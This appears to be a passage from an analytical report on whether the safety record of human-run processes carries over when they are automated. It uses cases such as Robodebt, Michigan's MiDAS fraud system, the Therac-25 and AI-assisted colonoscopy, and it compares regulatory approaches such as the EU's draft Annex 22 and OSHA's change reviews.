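Stanford had a large advantage because it started five years later and could read about Pittsburgh's mistakes. It adapted the commercial software to its own way of working and introduced electronic nursing notes at the same time. Such preparation seems to matter. Critics of Pittsburgh's rollout, including Sittig and colleagues (2006), pointed out that its intensive care staff had no ready-made order sets, so they had to enter each drug separately in an emergency. Seattle's children's hospital bought the same product and prepared order sets beforehand. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found that the death rate in its intensive care unit fell from 4.2 to 3.5 per cent, a change that could have been due to chance.

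The Pittsburgh and Stanford studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The Pittsburgh study covered only transferred children, many of whom needed treatment at once, while the Stanford study covered almost all inpatients. A rise in deaths among a small, very ill group could disappear in a hospital-wide average. Both studies also compared different patients at different times. Pittsburgh's five months with the software fell mostly in winter, when more children have serious infections. Stanford's comparison covered more than eight years, during which other parts of its care improved. In 2005, for example, the hospital introduced a team to respond to rapidly worsening patients, and an earlier study there linked that team to fewer deaths.

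Later evidence favours the software. Prgomet and colleagues (2017) combined studies of commercial systems in intensive care and found 85 per cent fewer prescribing errors and 12 per cent fewer deaths after hospitals introduced them. Pittsburgh therefore looks like an exception, but a hospital that relied on the average would have learned that it was an exception only after children had died. Anyone who watched staff prepare for an ambulance could easily have predicted the delays, and a rehearsal with a simulated patient would probably have exposed them.

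### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Doctors ordering drugs used their skill constantly, but they may use it less when AI helps them see, because the AI does some of the looking. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. If the AI fails or isn't available, the doctor has to find adenomas without it, and Bainbridge's argument implies that doctors will get worse at this with disuse.

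In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. They compared only the unassisted colonoscopies, using those from the three months before the change and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

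Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Corley and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer in the years after the examination. If the same relationship held in Poland, a fall of 6 points would correspond to a risk about 20 per cent higher.

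Critics doubt that AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. The date of the examination determined which patients had AI in the later period, but nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

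The AI-assisted examinations give the critics some support. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. If reliance on AI were the only change, doctors using it should have done at least as well as before. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower the later rates both with and without AI. But the result doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because AI might have made up for only part of that loss, and the drop from 28.4 per cent is small enough to be chance.

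The study is therefore a warning about the fallback, but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose. A better test would follow doctors over the same period at centres that adopt AI and similar centres that don't, and have them all examine the same recorded colonoscopies without AI. Using the same recordings would remove differences between patients, and the centres without AI would show how much detection changes for other reasons. The test should run for years and include young doctors who trained with AI.

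Budzyń and colleagues also raise a problem for trials of AI in colonoscopy, which use doctors working without AI as the human baseline. If those doctors have already grown used to AI, they may perform worse without it than they did before the technology existed. In the Polish centres, figures from the later period alone would show AI raising detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but the same doctors had a detection rate above both figures in the earlier period.

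## Trusted processes that caused harm after automation

Safety records show how often an automated process does harm but seldom explain why. Official inquiries can sometimes find the cause, because investigators can demand internal emails and question the people responsible. The best-documented case is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits. A royal commission, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and an anti-corruption commission have investigated it.

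### Checking welfare debts by hand

Australian law sets each fortnight's income support according to what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2004, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the annual totals their employers had given the tax office. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Ombudsman, the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious.

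An officer first asked the person for payslips. If these didn't settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could spread the annual total evenly over the period only if "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

There was good reason to treat this averaging as a last resort, because it could make honest people look as if they had hidden income. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads the income over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so a person who truthfully reported earning nothing for the last 13 fortnights would seem to have hidden $13,000.

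The process had a good reputation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), averaging apparently produced few overestimates of income and even fewer complaints, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could ask for a review.

### What Robodebt changed

The department introduced the new approach in July 2015 and put it fully online in September 2016. It kept the comparison with tax records but changed almost everything that followed:

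| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Staff investigated about 20,000 serious discrepancies a year | The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 |
| Contacting the person | An officer asked for payslips | A computer sent a letter, at first without the compliance team's phone number |
| Contacting the employer | An officer could demand payroll records | The department no longer did this |
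| Averaging | Officers used it as a last resort | The computer used it whenever fortnightly figures were missing |

According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the main change was that the department could now demand money based on an annual total from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. The burden of proof therefore moved to recipients, who had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

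Many people didn't know they had anything to prove. The department sent letters to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. Others logged in and confirmed the correct total for the year, without any warning that the computer would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

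A limited release in July 2016 involved about 1,000 people, but from September the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of cases its officers used to investigate in a year. The additional cases were also less likely to be real debts, because officers had always chosen the discrepancies most likely to be real. The royal commission thought the officers had probably already recovered most of the money owed.

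### Reassuring figures

A pilot in 2015 had given some warning. Only 40 per cent of the people who received a letter contacted the department, so most of the remaining cases would depend on averaging. The appeal rate in the pilot was about 2 per cent, which was below normal. This was weak evidence of accuracy, because people who don't know about a debt, or can't tell how the department calculated it, are unlikely to appeal.

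Glenn drew reassurance from a different figure, the share of people the department contacted who explained the discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing. This share was about 20 per cent under both the old process and the new one, and he reasoned that a rise would have been worrying. But the similarity is weak evidence about the other 80 per cent. In the old process, officers had usually checked those people's debts against payslips or payroll records, whereas under Robodebt the 80 per cent included people who had never replied.

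Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He also noted that the department hadn't modelled how many debts would be too high, and suggested that it test a large sample. In complaints his office investigated, one woman's debt fell from $5,874.53 to nothing, and another's fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 once staff used her payslips. People with badly wrong debts were more likely to complain, so these cases are probably worse than average.

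### Claims that nothing had changed

Officials defended Robodebt as a continuation of the existing process. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention income averaging and falsely said that the new approach wouldn't change how the department assessed income. When newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts in early 2017, ministers insisted that the system was the same as before.

In November 2014, a policy adviser in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and could produce the wrong debt. The department's lawyers raised a similar concern a month later. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were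 preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It cleared the four other people it investigated.

An independent reviewer examined Robodebt and let it continue, partly because officials had given the reviewer a false account. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing Robodebt's rules would have helped, because anyone who understood the law and could read the rules would have seen the income averaging.

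The government stopped relying on averaging alone after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. By then, according to The New Daily (2023), it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A class action settled in 2020 for about $1.2 billion, including refunds, $112 million in compensation and $398 million in debts that the government agreed to drop (nestegg, *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn*). The Adviser's *47,540 robodebt victims set to share in record $475m settlement* reports a further settlement of $475 million, subject to court approval. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It described families receiving debt notices at Christmas and young people in despair, and noted a press report of a young man's suicide.

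Robodebt met none of the four conditions for safety to carry over. It produced different results from the officers' on the same cases, took in weaker cases, and removed the employer check. Harm per case probably rose with volume too, because people with wrong debts spent hours on overloaded phone lines.

From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, averaging the income of anyone who didn't respond. They would have produced many of the same wrong debts, so a defender of automation could fairly say that the computer wasn't to blame. Robodebt therefore doesn't refute the carry-over argument, which applies only when the automated version does what the human-run one did. But the wish to automate was a major reason for changing the rules. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, and officers could never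 have phoned 783,000 people's employers. As with location tracking, the expense of the old process had also limited how many people it could harm.

### Whether the old process deserved its trust

The human-run process drew no complaints, but it was less sound than it seemed. According to the 2014 advice, the problem was averaging itself, whether a person or a computer did it, so even using it as a last resort was legally doubtful.

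Staff also used a related method called income apportionment when they didn't know exactly which days someone had worked. If a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, for example, staff would divide the pay between the two. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) says that the law didn't authorise this and that it led to many unlawful debts. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*, officials now trace the unlawful use back to at least 1991 and can't work out when or why it began. The public didn't learn that it was unlawful until August 2023.

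The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that income apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and held by about 3 million people. Robodebt had about 433,000 victims, so this trusted process may have affected roughly seven times as many people.

Income apportionment probably harmed each person much less than Robodebt did. In *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, the government gives the median affected debt as $330, while the average debt in Robodebt's pilot was about $2,500. The government also says apportionment came from a genuine misreading of the law and spared people paperwork. Some of the debts may hardly change when staff recalculate them. In June 2026 the High Court accepted the Department of Social Services' view of how to apply the law, and the department is offering up to $600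 for each eligible debt.

Premise 2 of the carry-over argument, that there are good grounds for trusting the human-run process, was therefore weak from the start. A program that copied the officers perfectly would have copied apportionment too. Few people complained, because to see the mistake they would have had to know the exact days they had worked, how the department had divided their pay and what the law required.

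### Fraud findings in Michigan

A similar failure had already happened in the US state of Michigan. From October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. In many cases the system made fraud findings by itself, which had previously required a member of staff. This removed the person who might have asked whether a mismatch in the records was an honest mistake or the employer's error.

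Associated Press (2017) reports that a review found errors in 93 per cent of the computer's findings of fraud. People sometimes attribute this figure to the state's Auditor General, who published a separate, critical audit of the agency. A reversal doesn't prove that the person owed nothing, because someone can be overpaid by accident. But with more than 20,000 such findings, the review implies that the state wrongly accused people of fraud at least 18,600 times.

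Staff involvement helped, but not nearly enough. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 more cases that the computer had flagged for fraud and in which staff had played some part. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

The cases with the 47.5 per cent error rate also began with the computer, and staff may have handled a different mix of cases, so the figure is not a human baseline and does not show that automation doubled the error rate. To know how much worse MiDAS was than the process it replaced, the agency would have needed to review a sample of fraud findings from before 2013 in the same way. The result does show that almost half of fraud accusations can be wrong even when a person is involved in the process.

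Averaging was again the main fault. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages. Officials in Michigan and Australia had separately made the same mistake, like the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, a month after Australia began averaging incomes on a large scale.

Michigan broke two conditions, since MiDAS reached findings that the evidence didn't support and many of those findings went unchecked. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, said that running a fully automated system for so long had violated federal law (Michigan Public, 2016). He called for a review of every remaining case, which the agency was carrying out the following year.

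### A safeguard that hid a fault

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, used software in place of physical safeguards rather than in place of a person. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which physically prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe state. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

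*The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20, an older machine, contained the same software error that played a part in the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. Interlocks on the Therac-20 limited the error's effects, so the software had seemed safe.

Suppose a program orders a dangerous dose once in 100,000 treatments, and an interlock stops all but one in 1,000 of those orders. In a million treatments the program would make the mistake about ten times, but the chance of an overdose would be only about 1 per cent, so the hospitals would have an almost perfect record. If the manufacturer then removed the interlock and left the program unchanged, the next million treatments would produce about ten overdoses.

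Safety depended on surrounding checks that were later removed. Before removing a check, people can count how often it catches a problem. If an interlock has tripped ten times, that is evidence that the machine still needs it, even if no patient has been harmed. Likewise, a supervisor sending back ten decisions a month suggests that the process still needs that review.

After the accidents, the manufacturer added a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent safety mechanism that protects against many kinds of hardware and software fault. It resembles the separate shutdown systems that Winther and Fredriksen recommend. But 30 years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Those backups may no longer be independent.

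Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so there is no official finding like the one on Robodebt, and only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software. The accidents were also unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in what people asked the software to do, such as leaving out a situation it would encounter. Robodebt fits that pattern, because its computers averaged incomes as officials had intended.

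### Software changes in 2025 and 2026

When an engineer wants to change a program, a colleague usually reads the change first, and the company tests it before releasing it. Many companies rely on this procedure to keep their computer systems running. AI is now changing it, because AI agents can write code much faster than people can read it.

By June 2026, agents triggered more than half of the about six million daily deployments at Vercel, a web hosting company, up from under 3 per cent six months earlier, according to company figures reported in *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026). The article notes that many of these deployments were only previews. It also cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes that were merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. Even if the total number of changes rose just as much, leaving the unreviewed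 share the same, more unreviewed changes would be reaching working systems.

In a survey of 200 engineering leaders that paddo also cites, 94 per cent rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at review, yet 78 per cent reported more incidents traceable to it. Reviewers may judge code by how tidy it looks, in which case agents' code could pass review more easily without being any safer in use. The increase in incidents could also come from the larger number of changes. As paddo points out, neither dataset follows individual changes from review to failure, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

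A series of outages in November 2026 involved AI less directly. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) counts major failures at seven organisations in five days, including a halt to all departures from American airports. In *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that banks and the US National Security Agency linked outages to hurried fixes for security flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026) gives a similar explanation in *A failure of implementation*.

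If they are right, AI sped up one step and overloaded the next. Suppose a team tests 20 repairs a month, and one in 200 causes an outage. That is about one outage every ten months. If AI finds enough flaws to require 200 repairs a month, the team has a tenth of the time for each. If one in 50 now causes an outage, there will be four a month. The written procedure hasn't changed, but the team built its record when it had ten times as long for each repair. Slowing down is also risky, because attackers can use a flaw until someone repairs it.

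Trusted human procedures can also let serious faults through. Microsoft, one of the seven organisations, said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. According to Woodruff, the company traced the problem to a fix it had released in July, which contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix had been in use around the world for more than three months before it caused the outage. Woodruff says that people had designed, reviewed and tested the failed systems in the traditional way.

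A large outage of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 also began with ordinary automation. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, relays the company's explanation that a program for managing internet addresses had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The program deleted the address that customers' computers needed to reach a database service. Testing each operation separately could easily have missed the problem, because the failure came from the operations interfering with each other.

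These outages are better evidence of weak points in companies' change procedures than of harm from AI agents, because none is a documented case of an agent following such a procedure and causing harm. Agents will now put more pressure on those weak points.

### Why cases can't give a failure rate

Failures like these attract inquiries, lawsuits and newspaper stories, but an office that automates its payslips and pays everyone correctly rarely does. If three automated processes have failed badly, we can't tell from the inquiries whether that is three out of ten or three out of 100,000.

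Case reports can also make a particular cause look more important than it is. Suppose organisations automate 1,000 processes and 50 of them cause serious harm. Investigators study the 50 and find that managers had removed a check in every one. The risk of removing a check depends on how often managers also did so in the 950 processes that went well. If they removed a check in 570 of them, 50 out of 620 removals, or 8 per cent, ended in serious harm. If they removed a check in only 95 of them, the figure is 50 out of 145, or 34 per cent. Investigators can't tell which is true without studying the successes.

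The bias also runs the other way, because failures can go unnoticed too. Income apportionment went on for about 30 years before the public learned that it was unlawful, and a mistake in an automated process could stay hidden for just as long. Harm is especially likely to stay hidden if it is small for each person, or if the people affected can't compare their cases. The known failures may therefore be a small part of all failures, as the known successes are of all successes.

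Michigan's review avoided part of this problem because it covered everyone the computer had accused, not just those who complained, so it measured how often that system's accusations were wrong. To learn how often automation fails in general, someone would have to list automated processes before knowing how they turned out, then follow all of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body could keep the list if it also inspected systems nobody had complained about.

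## Evidence that regulators require before a process is automated

Some regulators have rules about what a company must show when a machine takes over from people, or when a familiar process grows. The rules cover medicine factories, chemical plants and railways, and most are older than today's AI. These regulators all give some weight to the safety of the existing process, but they differ in what they accept as proof that the new version is as safe.

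### Matching the process in a medicine factory

Factories that make medicines for the European Union have to follow its rules on good manufacturing practice, and Annex 11 of these rules covers computer systems. When a computer system replaces a manual operation, the European Commission (2011) requires "no resultant decrease in product quality, process control or quality assurance" and no increase in the overall risk of the process. Health Canada's *Annex 11 to the good manufacturing practices guide* uses the same wording. In an earlier version, PIC/S (2007), an international association of medicines inspectorates, also asked companies to consider what they might lose by involving operators less, which was Bainbridge's concern. The 2011 principle leaves this out.

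PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft released for consultation in July 2025, would apply the principle to AI. It covers models that learn from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of records. Under a clause headed "No decrease", a company would have to set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The company would therefore need a baseline for how well its staff perform.

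Suppose a factory wants a model to inspect glass vials. Its staff catch 95 per cent of cracked vials and 80 per cent of vials with a stray fibre inside, while the model catches 99 per cent of the cracks but only 70 per cent of the fibres. If nine in ten defects are cracks, the model catches more defects overall (96.1 per cent, against 93.5 per cent for the staff), even though it is worse at finding fibres. To expose such differences, the draft requires companies to divide cases into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect, and to test enough of each. It doesn't explicitly require a model to match people in every subgroup, so whether this model would pass depends largely on the criteria that the company's own expert approves.

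The draft also doesn't specify how certain the company must be. If the model catches 190 of 200 cracked vials, its measured rate equals the staff's 95 per cent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent. A non-inferiority trial would deal with this uncertainty by fixing a margin, but the draft has none. A strict inspector could demand 95 per cent confidence that the model is at least as good as the staff. By the rule of three, the model would then have to catch all of about 60 cracked vials, or miss very few in a much larger test.

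Companies have to keep the test data out of training and log who has had access to it. Staff who have seen the test data can't train the model unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't. Otherwise the model could score well because its developers had fitted it to the test data. Once the model is in use, companies have to monitor its performance and inputs, and consider retesting it whenever the model or the process around it changes.

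Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example of why the inputs matter. A client of Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of production problems, and a quality team approved each rating. When staff compared several months of ratings, they found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a problem's description lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium, even in some cases that should have been high-risk. The reviewers had approved every rating because each looked reasonable on its own. Bhandari gives no figures, but the case shows that a person can check every output and still miss an error that a count of ratings by site would reveal.

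The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual job, and may need to have every output reviewed. This makes sense only if the reviewer can catch the model's mistakes, which Bhandari's reviewers couldn't.

These requirements cover three of the four conditions for a trusted human process to stay safe when AI automates it: similar outputs, similar inputs and working checks. None of the requirements depends on how many decisions the model will make.

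### The exclusion of language models

The draft covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical work, but may use them for other work if qualified staff make sure the outputs are suitable.

Repeatability makes a test more informative, because a model that passes today will treat the same cases the same way tomorrow. But a repeatable model can still be unreliable. If it misreads a certain kind of label, it will do so every time. Freezing a language model and always taking the most likely next word can make it almost perfectly repeatable, but doesn't make its answers true.

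Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that medicine factories have always depended on people, who vary from day to day, and control the risk through training, procedures and supervision. Drapeau sees a more serious problem in four of the draft's controls, which are hard to apply to a language model:

- A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen.
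- A model's explanation of an answer may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The probability a model gives to its words doesn't measure whether they are true, so it may not flag its own doubtful answers.
- A supplier can change a model that it hosts without the factory noticing.

A company could solve some of these problems by writing new test cases after the model's training ended, or by running a frozen copy on its own computers. The explanation problem is harder, as Anthropic's study of how Claude adds two numbers showed.

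Industry objected to the exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) recorded about 1,300 comments on the draft and a request from trade associations to allow language models in critical work under a strict, risk-based framework. According to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), many respondents opposed a ban on any particular technology.

The agency, whose inspectors helped write the draft, reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts whether guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) could reliably stop a model from inventing data, and what stress tests or failure analyses would prove it. It also asked whether there were critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

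EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry or professional associations as leads for all six topics on the open day. These speakers know how factories work, but many of their associations' members want to use the technology, so regulators would be wise to have someone else test the safeguards too. The drafting group met in private on the second day to review what the experts had said.

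In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group. Cuddy said the drafters would consider judging a model by its possible effect on patients and products, and by how well the company can reduce the risk, instead of by whether it is deterministic. That would be closer to the reasons people care about automation. It would also make inspectors' job harder, because it is much easier to check whether a model is deterministic than whether a guardrail works.

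Drapeau suggests testing the person and the AI together, as factories already test staff and room together for sterile filling. Staff run the line with a nutrient broth in place of the medicine, then check whether microbes grow. If they do, the whole arrangement fails, whether the room or someone's technique was at fault. In a similar test for AI, testers would plant mistakes, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, and count how many the reviewer catches under normal time pressure. A pass would apply only to that person, that version of the system and that task.

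The final text of Annex 22 is late. In February 2026 the agency expected to publish it by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending it to the Commission, and *Final Minutes* (EMA, 2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. The exclusion of language models is therefore only a proposal, and the drafters may soften it.

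American regulators have begun by applying duties that companies already had. According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a company that had used AI-written specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality staff. The FDA didn't need a rule about AI, because the company was already responsible for reviewing those documents.

### Replacement in kind

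Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required companies to review any change to a process that handles highly hazardous chemicals before making it, whether the change is to the chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. The exception is a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". For example, engineers can replace a worn-out pump without a review if the new one meets the same specification, but they need a review if its maximum pressure is higher than the specification allows.

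The carry-over argument has the same logic, that a replacement doesn't need a new safety review if it does what the original did. The exemption works for pumps because engineers can write down nearly everything that matters about them, such as flow, pressure, materials and seals.

An AI could qualify in a narrow role. Suppose a plant replaces a temperature sensor with one that uses a small neural network to correct its readings. If the new sensor meets a specification that covers accuracy, response time, operating range and what happens when the sensor fails, it may not matter that it contains a neural network. The plant would still need good evidence for the whole operating range, because a learned model can be accurate at every temperature tested and wrong at temperatures in between.

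An AI that replaces an operator is very unlikely to qualify. A person has no design specification, and the operator's written procedure leaves out much of the job, as the pharmacists' procedures did. Even if the AI made the same decisions, the plant would have to change its procedures for alarms and handovers, and those changes would need a review too. In 2009 OSHA told its inspectors that organisational changes, such as cutting staff, can also require a review if they affect the safety of the process.

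A review is much easier to pass than the test in Annex 22. The company has to set out the technical basis for the change, consider its effects on safety and health, update the operating procedures, authorise the change and train the staff it affects. It doesn't have to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. The review is useful mainly because someone has to ask beforehand what will be different. Asking this at the Pittsburgh children's hospital might have exposed the delays in ordering drugs.

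### When only the batch size changes

Drug companies often test a new tablet on patients using a small batch, then make bigger batches for sale. FDA guidance from 1995 on ordinary fast-dissolving tablets and capsules calls for new evidence when the batch size grows, even if the recipe, procedures and type of equipment stay the same. For batches up to ten times the size of the test batch, the company reports the change in its annual report and checks how one batch keeps over time. For larger batches, it also has to submit three months of results from storage in harsh conditions and measure how quickly the new tablets dissolve.

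The reason is partly geometric. If a mixing tank is enlarged to hold ten times as much and keeps its shape, its surface grows only about 4.6 times (10 to the power of ⅔). Each litre then has less than half as much surface through which to gain or lose heat, so workers can follow every step exactly and still produce a different tablet from the one made with the smaller tank.

The FDA's usual way to compare how two tablets dissolve is a similarity factor:

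f₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + D))

D is the average of the squared differences between the percentages dissolved at each time. Suppose the old tablets have released 40, 65, 85 and 95 per cent of the drug after 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes, and the new ones have released 34, 58, 80 and 93 per cent. The differences are 6, 7, 5 and 2, so D is 28.5 and f₂ is about 63. The two sets of results count as similar if f₂ is between 50 and 100. An f₂ of 50 corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points at every time.

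The same guidance puts in its lowest category of change a switch from moving ingredients by hand to using automated equipment, and it requires no additional dissolution test. The FDA is therefore less concerned about automating this simple step than about making a familiar product in batches more than ten times as large.

The effects of software can also change with volume, as when a navigation app sends too many drivers down one street. A regulator could let an AI system grow up to a fixed multiple of the tested volume, then require new measurements of harm per case before it grows further. Utah's phased approval of AI prescription renewals also ties expansion to evidence. The factor of ten comes from experience with tablets, though, and an automated benefits office might need a smaller one.

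### At least as safe overall

European railways use a principle that began in France, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new rail system has to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Suppose a metro line with drivers has ten injuries a year from people falling onto the track and four from closing doors. With driverless trains and platform screens, it would have three from falls and six from doors. The total drops from 14 to nine, so the new system passes if the injuries are equally serious. Because the principle compares whole systems, the new one can pass even though its doors injure more people and most of the improvement comes from the screens rather than the driverless trains.

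European Union law also limits which systems can serve as the comparison. Under the EU's 2013 regulation on assessing railway risks, a company that makes a significant change can justify it by comparing the new system with a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still be good enough to win approval today. It must also have similar functions, operating conditions and environment to the new system. If the two systems differ, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe. An independent body assesses the company's work.

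Income apportionment in Australia's benefits offices would have failed the requirement that the old system could still win approval, because the law didn't authorise apportionment. Conditions must also be similar, so a company can't use the record of a quiet rural line to justify trains on a crowded city one.

### Safety cases with a named comparator

A safety case is more flexible than any of these rules, because the company chooses how to argue that its system is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire. Regulators set the goals, and operators had to show how they would meet them. Offshore oil, railways and high-rise housing adopted it later, each after a disaster.

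*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. It recommends that developers name the comparator, the existing system or process they judge the new one against. For the vials, the claim could be that the model lets through no more defective vials than the day-shift inspectors. The evidence would be a test in which both examined the same vials. The argument would explain why those vials resemble the ones the factory makes. Because the claim names the day shift, a critic can ask about the night shift, whose inspectors may be more tired and miss more defects.

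| Approach | What the new version has to match | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Measured performance of the process it replaces | Tests on independent data, including subgroups |
| Replacement in kind | The design specification | Proof that it meets the specification, or else a review of the change |
| FDA scale-up guidance | The product from the tested batch size | Storage and dissolution tests at the new size |
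| European rail principle | A comparable system that could still win approval | An assessment that overall risk is no higher |
| Safety case with a comparator | Whatever baseline the developer names and defends | Any evidence that supports the argument |

This flexibility allows a developer to choose a weak comparator. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. The review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 highlighted the danger that safety cases can turn into paperwork. A safety case is therefore most useful when someone independent has the time and authority to reject it.

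### Disputes over the human baseline

One objection is that requiring a model only to match people sets too low a standard. If inspectors miss a fifth of the vials with fibres, a model that also misses a fifth would pass, even if a better one were available at little cost. British safety law instead requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which can mean doing better than the old process. The objection is stronger when automation also increases the number of cases.

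Standards could also slip each time a new model replaces the last. If a regulator tolerates an error rate half a percentage point higher each time, five new models could raise the rate from 2 to 4.5 per cent. Comparing every new model with the original human process, as well as with the previous model, would prevent this.

But a standard above the human baseline can do harm too. If a regulator rejects a model that makes half as many mistakes as the staff because an ideal system would make a quarter as many, the staff keep making twice as many mistakes as the model would. The right standard may even be lower than the performance of a trained professional. In a district with no radiologist, a scan may go unread for months unless an AI reads it. A regulator could reasonably accept the AI there and reject it in a city hospital with radiologists.

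A more practical objection is that hardly anyone knows the error rate of the human process. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured it for the work they want to automate. Lee and colleagues add that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified, so showing that AI is "no worse than before" may be weak evidence that it is safe.

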